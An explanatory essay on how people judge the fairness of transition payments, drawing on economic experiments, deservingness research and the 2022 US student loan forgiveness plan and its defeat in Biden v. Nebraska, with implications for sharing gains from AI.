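# How people judge the fairness of payments made during rapid economic change, and what this means for sharing AI's gains

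## How people judge unearned gains

When an economy changes quickly, governments sometimes send money to the people it hurts, or to the whole population. A transition scheme is any public payment or debt relief meant to help people through a large economic change. Examples from the United States include aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports, the 2020 supplement to unemployment pay, and attempts to cancel student loans. Artificial intelligence (AI) has prompted new proposals, since many people expect it to eliminate jobs while making some companies very rich.

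Transition schemes attract complaints about fairness, some from people who pay little or nothing towards them. A common complaint is that someone else has received a windfall, a gain they did not earn by effort or choice. A company's sudden profit or a household's unexpected payment can be a windfall. People often disagree about whether a payment is a windfall. A laid-off worker may see a cheque as partial repayment for a lost career, while a neighbour who still has a job sees it as free money.

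The neighbour is judging deservingness, which means whether a person ought to receive help. This is separate from legal entitlement, so someone can satisfy every condition in a statute and still seem undeserving to most voters. Such judgments usually involve a comparison. A person's reference group is the people whose treatment they compare with their own, who may be colleagues, neighbours, or everyone who took out a loan in the same year.

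Governments have reason to care about these judgments because they may affect a programme's political durability, meaning how well its existence and real value survive changes of government, court challenges and budget pressure. The definition includes real value because a legislature can shrink a benefit without voting to cut it. If a payment stays at $1,000 a month while prices double, it buys half as much.

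### Rules for dividing money

People who call a payment fair or unfair usually have a rule of division in mind, even if they never state it. The simplest rule is equal shares. A universal payment follows it by giving every resident or citizen the same sum, whatever their income or loss. Its defenders can argue that nobody has to prove anything to receive it, and that when nobody did anything to produce the money, nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else.

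Under a rule of need, money goes to the people whose situation is most pressing. In practice this means a targeted payment, which a government limits to people who meet a test of need, loss, place or group. Under a rule of repayment, people receive money according to how much they lost compared with what they had before. Someone who fell further receives more, even if that person remains better off than others who receive less. Compensation by cause is a narrower form of repayment, in which the government owes money only to people whose loss came from a named cause, such as imports or AI. A rule of reward for effort favours people who worked, saved, retrained or otherwise did their part.

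The rules can favor the same people. If a flood leaves a hard-working family destitute, the family has a claim under need, repayment and effort. Rapid economic change tends to make the rules favor different people, because those who lose the most money may be those who had the most to begin with.

### Four neighbours and a fund of $40,000

Suppose a fund has $40,000 to divide among four neighbours. A lost a $90,000 job to AI this year, has borrowed $20,000 to retrain, and is still out of work. B lost a $30,000 job for another reason and is also still out of work. C still has a job that pays $50,000. D lost a job to AI two years ago but has found a new one and repaid the $20,000 she borrowed.

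| Rule | A | B | C | D | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | A and B, because C lost nothing |
| Compensation by cause (jobs lost to AI this year) | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | B, who also lost a job; D, who lost hers too early |
| Need (no job at present) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | A, who lost more than B; D, who had no such help |
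| Debt relief (loans still outstanding) | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | D, who repaid; B, who did not borrow |

Under equal shares, C receives $10,000 on top of a full salary, so C's payment is the clearest windfall of the four. A and B can object that the fund spent a quarter of its money on someone who lost nothing. The payment also replaces only 11 percent of a year's pay for A, compared with 33 percent for B. Still, none of the four can say that the fund left them out.

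Compensation by cause has nearly the opposite result. If the fund covers only jobs lost to AI this year, A gets the entire $40,000, which is more than B used to earn in a year. B is also out of work and has bills to pay, but gets nothing because AI didn't cause the loss. D did lose a job to AI, but gets nothing because it happened before this year. The fund could cover earlier losses and pay A and D $20,000 each, but B would still get nothing, and a fifth neighbour whose job disappeared three years ago could then ask for the same.

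A fund that repaid lost wages in proportion, regardless of why they were lost, would give A $30,000 and B $10,000, a third of a year's pay for each. This counts as equal treatment if measured as a percentage of pay, but not if measured in dollars.

If unemployment is the test of need, A and B get $20,000 each, which is 22 percent of a year's pay for A and two thirds for B. A test that also counted savings might exclude A, who had years on $90,000 in which to save, and give all $40,000 to B. C gets nothing under either test and, if the money comes from taxes, helps pay for the fund. D can say that she was in A's position two years ago and nobody set up a fund then.

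Debt relief clears A's loan and leaves $20,000 unspent. B, who may have avoided a training course for fear of debt, gets nothing. D has the strongest complaint. She and A lost jobs to the same cause and borrowed the same sum, and she gets nothing only because she repaid her loan. The remaining $20,000 is exactly enough to refund her. That would answer her complaint but still leave B, who has no job and lost the smaller of the two salaries, with nothing.

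The table has no row for reward for effort because these facts do not settle what rewarding effort would require. All four could claim to have made an effort, since D repaid a debt, A is retraining, C goes to work every day, and B may have sent out a hundred applications.

### The CARIN criteria

People also judge the recipients themselves. Researchers on the welfare state have identified five considerations that recur in these judgments: control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need (CARIN). *Deservingness and the Politics of Student Debt Relief* (2023), a study of American attitudes to loan cancellation, sets them out following the work of the sociologist Wim van Oorschot.

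Control is the degree to which a person seems responsible for their own situation. A would seem blameless if an employer had replaced A's whole department with software, but less so if A had turned down retraining the year before. Attitude covers being likeable, well behaved and thankful for help. If B thanks the fund while A tells the local newspaper that $20,000 is an insult, B is likely to gain sympathy and A to lose some. Reciprocity means having earned support through hard work or contributions to society. D can point to her repayments, and C to years of paying taxes. Identity means shared membership of a group. Residents who went to school with C may accept C's claim more easily than that of B, who moved in last spring. Need is the most basic of the five, and B, who has no wage and perhaps no savings, shows it most clearly.

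The criteria do not carry equal weight. Need comes first, because people rarely consider helping someone who lacks nothing, and surveys have repeatedly found that the public regards elderly and disabled people as the most deserving. But control can override need. In van Oorschot's account, once the public blames a person entirely for being in need, the other criteria stop mattering. Similarly, people become less willing to fund medical treatment when they hear that patients brought an illness on themselves. Some critics have objected that the five criteria overlap, but other researchers have measured and tested them separately.

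A single action can also strengthen a person's claim under one criterion and weaken it under another. D showed reciprocity by repaying her loan, but she also removed the need that would have qualified her for relief. *Deservingness and the Politics of Student Debt Relief* reports that American survey respondents favoured borrowers in greater need and borrowers who had made an effort to repay.

### Why being passed over can hurt

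When the fund clears A's loan, D may feel that she has lost something, even though her bank balance hasn't changed. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people experience outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. If D belongs to no group that receives relief, her reference point is probably her own situation last month, and she has lost nothing relative to it. If she compares herself with A, who received $20,000 of relief, she is $20,000 short of her reference point. Announcements can also shift the reference point. If the fund promises equal shares and then switches to a test of need, C loses an expected $10,000 that was never paid.

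The reference group people choose therefore matters a good deal and is hard to predict. People may compare themselves with their neighbours, which is why economists have looked for envy in villages where only some households received cash payments. They may equally compare themselves with people in the same trade or with the same debt, wherever those people live.

A second reaction has more to do with pride. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, a scholar of law and psychology, has studied the fear of being played for a fool, which is the fear of cooperating or keeping to the rules while others profit from it. Under debt relief, B and D both receive nothing, but D can trace this result to her own good conduct, since she would have received $20,000 had she kept the loan. She may feel foolish even if nobody meant to trick her, and even if she thinks A deserves the help.

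This fear could lead people to oppose payments that cost them nothing, and it may affect what they do next. Someone who feels foolish for repaying one loan has a reason to delay repaying another in case relief comes again. A refund would restore D's money but might do less for B or C, who could now wonder whether they should have borrowed.

### Earned and unearned money

To study how many people would agree with the complaints the neighbours could make, economists have run small experiments with real money. The basic tool is the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing. *Preferences over Income Distributions* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2007), a survey of such games, reports that dictators in the classic version give away about 20 percent on average. Roughly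 a fifth of them split the money equally, and about a third keep it all.

In the classic dictator game, the dictator's money is a windfall from the experimenter. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators earn it first. Participants answered 17 questions from the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, and received $40 for a high score or $10 for a low one. They then decided how much to share with someone who had earned nothing. Fewer than one in five dictators kept everything when the money was a gift from the experimenter, compared with at least two thirds when they had earned it.

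In another version, the researchers combined earned money with complete anonymity, so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. About 95 percent of dictators gave nothing. Anonymity alone cannot account for this result, because in an earlier study by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, dictators who had the same anonymity but unearned money still shared in about 40 percent of cases.

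Cherry and colleagues concluded that people behave as the theory of self-interest predicts once they regard the money as legitimately theirs. But a dictator who keeps what she earned may instead be applying a fairness rule that rewards effort and happens to favour her. The experiment cannot distinguish these motives, because the person making the decision also had the best claim to the money under the effort rule.

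The recipients in that experiment had also done no work, which may have made it easier to leave them with nothing. In *Do haves count have-nots' work?*, Ogawa, Takemoto and colleagues (2009) varied who worked in sessions at a Japanese university. Depending on the session, the dictators, the recipients, both or neither took a test of 100 addition and subtraction problems. Dictators who had not worked received 1,200 yen, about $11 at the time, while those who had worked received up to that amount, depending on their score. Recipients were not paid for their work, though it might have won them the dictator's goodwill.

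Dictators gave 17 percent on average when neither side had worked and 28 percent when only the recipient had. Dictators who had worked gave 11 percent to recipients who had not and 10 percent to recipients who had taken the same test. The recipient's effort increased giving by people who held a windfall but made no detectable difference to people who had earned their money. If the pattern extends beyond the laboratory, someone like C, who thinks of a salary as the product of hard work, may give A and B little credit for their work. The evidence for this is thin. Each version had between 18 and 28 dictators with usable data, and the increase for hard-working recipients was clear in one of the two statistical analyses and borderline in the other.

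In dictator games, where the recipient has no say, people who earned their money give less of it away. *A tale of two Koreas*, a study of property rights and fairness, describes this finding as the consensus of the literature. The effect may not hold when the recipient can respond. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject an offer, leaving both players with nothing. Since the 1990s, economists had believed that people who earned the right to make the offer would offer less. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, none of which reproduced the effect. Recipients of public money can vote and protest, so in this respect they are more like the second player in an ultimatum game than the recipient in a dictator game.

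### Disagreement about what is fair

In a dictator game with unearned money, almost everyone would agree that the fair split is half each. When the players have produced the money themselves, people who care equally about being fair may disagree about which split is fair. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment designed to measure this disagreement.

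The participants were 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each started with 300 kroner, about $50, and could invest some of it in each of two games. Students chose how much to invest, but a lottery determined whether their investments would double or quadruple. In each game, two students then saw what both had invested and produced, and each proposed a division of the total. One of the two proposals was chosen at random to take effect.

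Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while the other invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. A strict egalitarian, who considers all inequalities unfair, would give each of them 500. A libertarian, in the sense used here, would let each keep what they produced. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not their luck. The first student made two thirds of the total investment, so on this view they should get two thirds of the total income, or 667 kroner, and the second should get 333.

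The offers alone do not reveal who holds which ideal, because most people also want money for themselves. Cappelen and colleagues therefore modelled the two motives together. In their model a student chooses an amount *y* to keep so as to maximise

*V* = γ*y* − β(*y* − *m*)² / 2*X*

where *X* is the total income, *m* is the amount the student considers fair to keep, γ is the weight on money and β is the weight on fairness. The first term grows as the student keeps more. The second is a penalty that rises steeply as the student departs from the fair amount. Where the student does not simply take everything, the best choice is *y* = *m* + γ*X*/β. A student with a very large β keeps close to the fair share, and one with a small β takes far more. Because every student faced two divisions with different mixtures of investment and luck, the researchers could estimate how common each ideal was in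 the group, although they could not classify individuals.

They estimated that 43.5 percent were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. The margins of error are too wide to be sure which of the first two groups is larger. It seems more certain that students in a fairly uniform group held different ideals, and that more than half of them cared about what the other person had invested. The weight they gave to fairness varied just as much. About 35 percent of students gave it so little weight that their most likely choice was to offer nothing, while another 35 percent acted mostly in line with their ideal.

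The evidence suggests that most of these disagreements were sincere, and that people were not simply adopting whichever principle paid them best. The researchers compared pairs in which all three ideals called for an equal split with pairs in which the ideals could conflict, so that a student could pick the most profitable one. Students asked for 71 percent of the total in the first case and 73 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. This does not rule out self-deception.

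The distinction between choice and luck applies fairly directly to the four neighbours. A's lost job resembles a low rate of return, because nobody chooses whether their occupation will be easy to automate. Borrowing and repaying are closer to investment decisions. A liberal egalitarian might therefore support helping A with the lost job but hesitate to cancel A's loan while D gets no refund. A strict egalitarian would care mainly about how well off each of the four ends up.

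### Judging other people's luck

In the experiments described so far, the person deciding had money at stake. Voters debating a transition scheme are often judging payments to other people. *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020) studied such judgments by recruiting 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians as impartial spectators. Both samples were broadly representative of their countries in age, gender and region.

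The spectators made decisions about real workers, whom the researchers had hired through an online labour market to complete short tasks. In each pair of workers, one initially earned $6 and the other nothing. A spectator could leave this unchanged or move some or all of the money to the other worker, and the researchers paid the workers accordingly. One group of spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6. A second group learned that the money had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery again decided, but each dollar that reached the unlucky worker cost the lucky one two dollars, so an equal split left each with $2 instead of $3.

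| Spectators who split the money equally | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery decided earnings | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Productivity decided earnings | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Lottery decided earnings, wasteful transfers | 58.1% | 76.0% |

The reason for the inequality made a large difference in both countries. Most spectators cancelled out a lottery win, and most let a productive worker keep more. Waste made hardly any difference, and more than half of the Americans were willing to destroy a third of the money to give two strangers equal amounts. This suggests that arguments about cost and efficiency, which take up much of the debate over public programmes, may persuade fewer people than arguments about who earned what. Voters might react more strongly to waste if the money came from their own taxes.

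Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how many people held each view of fairness. Spectators who split the money equally even when one worker had been more productive counted as egalitarians, who made up 15 percent of Americans and 36 percent of Norwegians. Those who left everything with a lottery winner counted as libertarians, who made up 29 percent of Americans and 14 percent of Norwegians. Meritocrats, who accept unequal pay for unequal productivity but not for luck, were the largest group in both countries. They made up 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians, a difference too small to be meaningful. Americans accepted more inequality overall because more of them were libertarians and fewer were egalitarians.

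These proportions imply that any description of a payment will fail to persuade part of the public. The argument that someone lost a job purely through bad luck is well suited to meritocrats. It adds little for egalitarians, who would close the gap anyway, and it does not persuade people who think that even a lottery winner should keep the prize.

### From $6 to a public programme

Some evidence suggests that people's choices over a few dollars reflect their political opinions. Spectators who left more inequality between the workers were also more likely to say that society should not try to equalise incomes, and this link was equally strong in both countries. When Almås and colleagues asked a later group about elections, 73 percent of Americans and 68 percent of Norwegians said that their view of a fair income distribution was very or moderately important to how they voted. People may overstate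 such motives, but the answers fit the choices they made.

Unlike voters, the spectators knew for certain whether luck or productivity had produced the inequality, which is often the main point of dispute in public life. Economists have long suggested that two societies could share the same idea of fairness and still support very different levels of redistribution, because one believes that income comes from hard work and the other believes that it comes from luck. The same may happen with job losses. Two meritocrats could disagree about A because one thinks that AI arrived without warning and the other thinks that anyone in that profession should have seen it coming. Better information might settle their argument, but it would do little to settle one between a meritocrat and a libertarian.

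Luck comes in several kinds, and a lottery is an unusually pure one. Almås and colleagues note that people may treat accidents of birth differently from shocks in the labour market, and that merit could mean ability, effort or output. Their spectators knew only which worker had produced more, not which had tried harder. Someone comparing A's retraining with B's job search would want to know who had tried harder.

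The experiments also provide little evidence about repayment of loss. None of the online workers had a previous salary to lose, and the researchers deliberately avoided creating expectations by not announcing the pay in advance and not telling workers who had won. In a follow-up with 1,340 new spectators, some knew that the workers had learned the lottery result, but this hardly affected their decisions. That is mild evidence that disappointment over a small prize does not sway an impartial observer. It does not show how people would weigh the loss of a $90,000 career against the loss of a $30,000 one.

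The impartial spectator is a reasonable stand-in for a voter with no personal connection to the scheme. D does have a connection, because she has a history with the same kind of loan that the fund is about to cancel and can compare her treatment with a neighbour's.

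## Student loan forgiveness in the United States

In August 2022, President Joe Biden announced a plan that would have put millions of Americans in D's position. The government would have cancelled up to $10,000 of debt for most people with federal student loans, while people who had finished repaying theirs would have received nothing.

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court decision that ended the plan, sets out its terms. Borrowers qualified if their income in 2020 or 2021 was below $125,000, or below $250,000 for married couples filing jointly. Those who had received a Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poorer families, could have up to $20,000 cancelled. The Congressional Budget Office expected the plan to cancel about $430 billion, or 27 percent of the $1.6 trillion borrowers owed. About 20 million people would have owed nothing, and the median debt of another 23 million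 would have fallen from $29,400 to $13,600.

### Who would have gained

The Department of Education estimated that the plan would cover 98.5 percent of borrowers, so the income caps excluded very few of them. Eligibility depended mainly on having federal student loans, which roughly one American in eight had, according to Michigan Public (2023). If the government had instead divided $430 billion equally among the whole population, each person would have received about $1,250.

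Opponents of the plan tended to talk about lawyers and doctors, and supporters about people struggling to get by. Both could cite figures that supported their case. According to *Deservingness and the Politics of Student Debt Relief*, by SoRelle and Laws, about 38 percent of borrowers never received a four-year degree, and 0.3 percent went to an Ivy League university. Jason Delisle of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that people with advanced degrees accounted for 42 percent of all student debt. These figures are compatible because the first two are shares of borrowers and the third is a share of the money owed.

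A fixed sum per person cancels a larger share of a small debt than of a large one. Someone who left a community college owing $8,000 would have been free of debt. A lawyer who owed $150,000 would still have owed at least $130,000, but would have had more dollars forgiven. A lawyer earning $200,000 would have failed the income test, but a newly qualified one could have passed, because the test was based on recent income, not future earnings.

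The cancelled balance can also exaggerate what a low earner gains. Some repayment plans set monthly payments based on income and eventually forgive whatever is left. A borrower on such a plan who never earns much might not have repaid the last $10,000 anyway, whereas a high earner would have repaid every dollar. This is one reason cancelling all student debt would favour people with high incomes.

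Campaigners for the plan emphasised race as well as income. In March 2023, Kat Welbeck of the Student Borrower Protection Center said on the WNYC Studios radio programme *SCOTUS To Decide Student Loan Forgiveness* that the plan would clear the entire debt of nearly half of Latino borrowers and nearly a quarter of Black borrowers.

### How the plan failed in court

The administration relied on the HEROES Act of 2003, which lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency so that the emergency does not leave borrowers worse off on their loans. This is a form of compensation by cause, and the cause here was the COVID-19 pandemic. But borrowers did not have to show that the pandemic had hurt them financially, so someone whose salary had risen in 2020 could qualify as easily as someone who had lost a job.

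Six states with Republican attorneys general sued. Howe reports in *Biden’s student-loan forgiveness plan gets cold reception from conservative justices* that their lawyer told the Supreme Court the plan would erase the whole debt of 20 million people, which went well beyond returning borrowers to their earlier position. Elizabeth Prelogar, arguing for the government, replied that borrowers needed the relief to avoid falling behind. The government had suspended loan payments in March 2020, and many people were about to face monthly bills for the first time in years.

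In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the plan by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the issue was "not whether something should be done; it is who has the authority". The majority held that to "modify" a rule means to make modest changes to it, and that the Secretary had in effect written a new law. It also held that a decision of this size needed clear permission from Congress.

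Public disagreement about the plan played a part in the majority's reasoning, though the majority did not strike it down for being unfair. Roberts cited the "sharp debates" over forgiveness as a sign that Congress would have wanted to decide the matter itself. He also noted that the Education Department's lawyers concluded in January 2021 that the Secretary could not cancel debts en masse, and that the department reversed this opinion after Biden took office.

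To sue, the states had to show that the plan would harm at least one of them. Missouri met this requirement because MOHELA, a company it had created to manage student loans, stood to lose $44 million a year in fees. Two borrowers brought a separate case, which the Court dismissed for lack of standing. One of them, Myra Brown, could get no relief because commercial lenders held her loans, and the other, Alexander Taylor, could get $10,000 but not $20,000. Nobody in either case sued as someone who had repaid their loans, avoided borrowing or not gone to college. Such people were unlikely to win in court, because seeing someone else receive a benefit is not ordinarily a legal injury.

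### Relief since the ruling

In April 2024 the administration tried again under a different law, the Higher Education Act. AP-NORC's *Views toward student loan relief are tied to partisanship* (2024) describes the new plan, which covered borrowers who owed more than they had borrowed because interest had built up, who had enrolled in courses of little financial value, or who faced hardship that would prevent them from repaying. Each condition was a reason why that particular borrower deserved help, which the 2022 plan had not given. The department withdrew the proposals in December 2024 before they took effect. The courts also blocked SAVE, a more generous plan that based repayments on income, and Congress voted in 2025 to phase it out.

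Older, narrower programmes have fared better. They forgive the debts of people with severe disabilities, people whose colleges closed or defrauded them, and people who have worked in public service for 10 years or made payments under certain plans for 20 to 25 years. Dinerstein, Earnest and colleagues (2025), in *Student Loan Forgiveness*, put the debt that the government ordered cancelled from March 2021 at $132 billion. This is nearly a third of what the failed plan would have cancelled, but the cancellations attracted much less controversy.

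The second Trump administration wanted to exclude employers that it judged to be engaged in certain illegal activities from the forgiveness programme for public servants. Phillips's *Trump administration ends legal battle to overhaul student loan forgiveness program* (2026) reports that it dropped two appeals over this overhaul in October 2026. Federal relief in late 2026 consists of targeted programmes with separate conditions, some of which have recently changed, according to CBS News' *Who qualifies for student loan forgiveness in 2026?* (2026). Payouts have continued, and in August Scripps News' *Long-waited relief headed to thousands of student loan borrowers* (2026) reported that thousands of borrowers were due to receive relief.

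The narrower programmes may have lasted because they help people the public considers deserving, such as victims of fraud. They also have a firmer legal basis than the 2022 plan. It is unclear from the American experience which advantage mattered more, because the same programmes had both.

### Fairness at the oral argument

The justices heard the two cases on 28 February 2023, and several asked whether the plan was fair. In the recording that WNYC Studios broadcast, Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the "cost to other persons in terms of fairness". He mentioned people who had paid their loans, people who had "planned their lives around not seeking loans", and people who could not get such loans. He said half a trillion dollars was going to "one group of favored persons".

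Gorsuch may have been summarising the challengers' case rather than giving his own opinion. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Justices Conjure Up Lawn Care Strawman* quotes him as beginning with "what I think they argue is missing", words that WNYC's rushed radio transcript garbles.

Roberts compared two people leaving high school, one who borrows money to go to college and another who borrows from a bank to start a lawn-care business. He observed that the graduate will probably end up better off, and asked why the government should forgive the graduate's loan and not the other. According to *Standing for Gravediggers?* (Dorf, 2023), Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito both accepted that this was not in itself a legal question, but they wanted to know whether the Secretary had considered it. Alito asked whether the people left out were "somehow less deserving of solicitude".

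The liberal justices responded mainly by pointing to the law. Justice Elena Kagan said that Congress had given the Secretary power over student loans but not over loans for lawn care. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said, "There's inherent unfairness in society because we're not a society of unlimited resources," and added that every law covers some people and leaves others out. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson mentioned the pandemic aid given to companies and asked whether it had been unfair to people who did not own a company. Balls and Strikes, a website hostile to the Court's conservative majority, noted that Roberts had written in a 2019 case about electoral maps that questions about what is fair are "political, not legal".

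These replies explain how an unfair plan could still be lawful, but they do not show that it was fair. Dorf, a law professor who thought the challengers had no right to sue, wrote that a completely honest answer would admit that it is unfair to relieve student debtors and not other people with equally heavy debts. That answer would then blame Congress, which had given no agency the power to forgive those other debts. Dorf doubted that this would have helped the government, because the conservative justices could have taken it as another reason to leave the matter to Congress.

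### People who had repaid

Gorsuch and Roberts between them described three groups of people. Those who had already repaid their loans come closest to D. They borrowed under the same rules as the people about to receive relief, and perhaps lived with their parents until they were 30 or put off having children in order to repay. Relief would make that sacrifice look pointless, and they might fear they had been taken advantage of. They could also warn that future borrowers will learn to repay as slowly as possible.

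Justice Clarence Thomas is one such person. He did not finish paying for Yale Law School until he was about 45, when he had served more than two years on the Supreme Court (Fortune, 2023).

The usual reply is that no reform could start if everyone who suffered under the old rules had to be compensated first. Suppose a country wants to abolish hospital fees. If the government had to refund every past patient first, it would probably never abolish the fees, and future patients would have to keep paying because past ones had. Forgiving other people's debt also doesn't make those who repaid their loans poorer, except through their taxes.

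This reply works better for a permanent reform than for a single round of cancellation. Once a country abolishes hospital fees, all later patients benefit. The 2022 plan covered only existing loans, so it would not have cancelled the debt of students who enrolled the next year. A past payer could therefore say that the plan favored borrowers from a certain period and left earlier and later borrowers to pay in full. The administration could partly answer this objection because it also proposed easier repayment terms that would have helped later borrowers.

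Others reply that earlier generations had it easier. A column in Black Commentator, using figures from Business Insider, put the cost of four years at a public college at about $39,780 for students who started in 1973 and $90,875 for recent ones, both in today's dollars. That difference is a good answer to a 1977 graduate, but a weak one to someone who started college in 2010, paid almost as much as today's students, and finished repaying the loan a year before Biden's announcement.

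The government could also have refunded people who had already repaid their student loans. But a Cato Institute poll (2022) found that about one in ten American adults were repaying student loans and 23 percent had already repaid them. Giving each person in the second group the same sum as those in the first could have more than doubled the cost of the plan, and it would still have left out everyone who never borrowed.

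### People who avoided borrowing

Some people made large sacrifices to avoid borrowing at all, such as turning down the university they wanted, working nights, or joining the army to get their tuition paid. If they had known that the government would later cancel $10,000 of debt, they might have chosen differently. Their loss is harder to prove than that of people who repaid their loans, who can show how much they paid. Refunding past payers would make the position of those who never borrowed worse, because they would then be the only group to get nothing for their sacrifices.

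One reply is that avoiding debt had its own rewards. People who avoided loans never paid interest or worried about default, while borrowers took a risk that turned out badly for many of them. Another is that the government has no practical way to identify who gave something up to avoid debt. In the poll by the Cato Institute, 63 percent of adults had never taken out a student loan. They included people who chose a cheaper college, did not go to college at all, or had parents who paid. Compensating everyone who had not borrowed would send money to some of the richest families in the country.

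The presenter of the WNYC Studios programme wondered whether Gorsuch's complaint was simply that forgiveness was unfair to people with wealthy parents. This overlooks students who worked nights to avoid borrowing. Wealthy non-borrowers have a weak claim based on need or effort. Frugal non-borrowers have a good claim based on effort, but a government cannot easily tell them apart from the wealthy.

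### People who never went to college

The complaint of Roberts's lawn-care owner does not depend on past sacrifice. People like him earn less on average than graduates, and his taxes would help pay for a graduate's relief. Senator Tom Cotton asked in 2022 why a trucker who did not go to college should have to pay off a lawyer's loan. This seems to me the most serious of the three objections, because it appeals to need, which people tend to put first, and because it would apply equally to a permanent reform.

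One reply to Roberts is that more than a third of borrowers have no four-year degree, so they carry the debt without the earnings he had in mind. The plan also offered more to Pell Grant recipients, who come from poorer families. As for the lawn-care business, the government had forgiven hundreds of billions of dollars in pandemic loans to companies, and Balls and Strikes pointed out that landscaping firms received some of them. One could add that unfairness to the business owner is a reason to help him too, and that refusing to help the student leaves the owner no better off.

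These points answer only part of the objection. A trucker with a car loan and no business got nothing from either programme, while a couple with an income of $240,000 could have had $20,000 cancelled if both had student loans.

Some people without degrees do not share the resentment of student loan forgiveness that politicians attribute to them. In an AP-NORC poll on forgiving the loans of borrowers in financial hardship, 66 percent of Republicans with a college degree were opposed, compared with 45 percent of Republicans without one. Among Democrats, 68 percent of graduates were in favour, compared with 53 percent of non-graduates. Having a degree seems to move people towards their party's position more than towards the interests of other graduates.

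### Which borrowers people favour

Three months before Biden's announcement, SoRelle and Laws surveyed 1,503 American adults online. About half of them, 747 people, took part in a conjoint experiment, in which each person compared six pairs of imaginary borrowers. The borrowers varied at random in eight ways: occupation, race, employment status, type of college, level of degree, remaining debt, time spent repaying, and whether they had kept up with their payments. Respondents chose which borrower in each pair more deserved to have a large part of their debt forgiven, then rated each borrower from one to five.

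Because the features varied at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. They compared how often people chose borrowers with a given feature, such as teachers, with how often they chose borrowers with a baseline feature, such as doctors.

| Feature | Effect on being chosen as more deserving |
|---|---|
| Time spent repaying | Higher for anyone who had begun, and highest after more than five years |
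| Occupation | Higher for teachers, restaurant servers and small business owners than for doctors |
| Type of college | Higher for every other type than for the Ivy League |
| Employment | Lower for people without a job who were not looking for one; no penalty for those who were looking |
| Remaining debt | Higher for people who owed more than $10,000 |
| Race | Higher for borrowers of colour than for white borrowers |
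| Level of degree | No clear effect |
| Payment record | No consistent effect |

The first result was that respondents rewarded people for having paid, which suggests that many would sympathise with D. But a plan that cancels only outstanding debt cannot reward the people who paid the most, because they have nothing left to cancel.

When respondents explained their choices in their own words, employment came up most often, in 37 percent of answers. One person called people who were not looking for work "deadbeats who do not deserve forgiveness". Another 28 percent mentioned occupation, usually as a sign of whether the borrower could afford to repay. A few blamed the borrower, asking why anyone would borrow so much to enter a badly paid profession. Surprisingly, graduate degrees showed no effect, even though opponents of forgiveness often brought them up. Perhaps respondents had already accounted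 for future income when they considered occupation.

Democrats and Republicans judged borrowers in much the same way. The main difference was that Democrats favoured people with larger debts, while the size of the debt had no consistent effect on Republicans' judgements.

### Arguments that changed few minds

In a second experiment, SoRelle and Laws tested whether politicians' arguments would change support for forgiveness in general. Respondents read a short news extract and then said whether they would support a plan to forgive federal student debt. A comparison group read an extract with no such argument. In the other extracts, the argument was that forgiveness would help struggling middle-class and working-class people, that it would both help them and narrow the racial wealth gap, or that it would mostly benefit wealthy professionals. One extract combined arguments from both sides, and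 two attributed the arguments to party leaders.

None of these arguments changed Democrats' support. Republicans' support fell by about four tenths of a point on a five-point scale when they read that wealthy professionals would benefit, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. It also fell by about a third of a point when they read about the racial wealth gap, even though respondents in the first experiment had tended to favour Black borrowers. Arguments for forgiveness did not increase support, and hearing both sides had no effect.

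One explanation is that Democrats had little room to become more supportive. Another is that choosing between two borrowers is a different task from judging a policy. Someone who thinks a teacher deserves relief more than a doctor may still believe both should get it, or that neither should. About 17 percent of respondents volunteered that they wanted forgiveness for everyone.

The experiments are better evidence of what sways people than of how many support forgiveness. The researchers matched their sample to the population by age, gender and race, but almost three times as many of the borrower judgments they analysed came from Democrats as from Republicans. They also split the sample among seven versions of the news extract, so they could have missed small effects. Their conclusion that relief may be "both good policy and good politics" for Democrats makes their own sympathies fairly clear.

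### What the polls found

If repaying their own loans made people resent forgiveness, people who repaid their loans should oppose it more than people who never borrowed. Two polls with very different sponsors allow this comparison.

| | Now repaying | Already repaid | Never borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, May 2024: federal debt relief is extremely or very important | 54% | 31% | 34% |
| Cato Institute, August 2022: support cancelling up to $10,000 | 88% | 62% | 59% |
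| Cato Institute: support it if it raises their taxes | 55% | 36% | 33% |
| Cato Institute: support it if it mainly benefits people with higher incomes | 49% | 27% | 30% |
| Cato Institute: support it if colleges raise their prices | 31% | 20% | 25% |

In both polls, the large gap is between current borrowers and everyone else. Past payers and people who never borrowed gave similar answers, and the three-point difference in the first row is well within the margin of error. Most past payers supported cancellation when the question mentioned no costs. Some of them surely feel cheated, but there is no sign in the polls that this turns past payers as a group against relief. SoRelle and Laws likewise found that people who had ever had student loans were more supportive than people who had not.

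Support in Cato's poll also depended heavily on the wording of the question. At first, 64 percent of respondents supported cancellation, but 64 percent opposed it if it would raise their taxes. Among Democrats, 56 percent would still have supported cancellation with higher taxes, but they too turned against it if colleges would raise their prices. Unlike the poll's respondents, spectators in the experiment by Almås and colleagues were dividing someone else's money, and they hardly reacted to waste.

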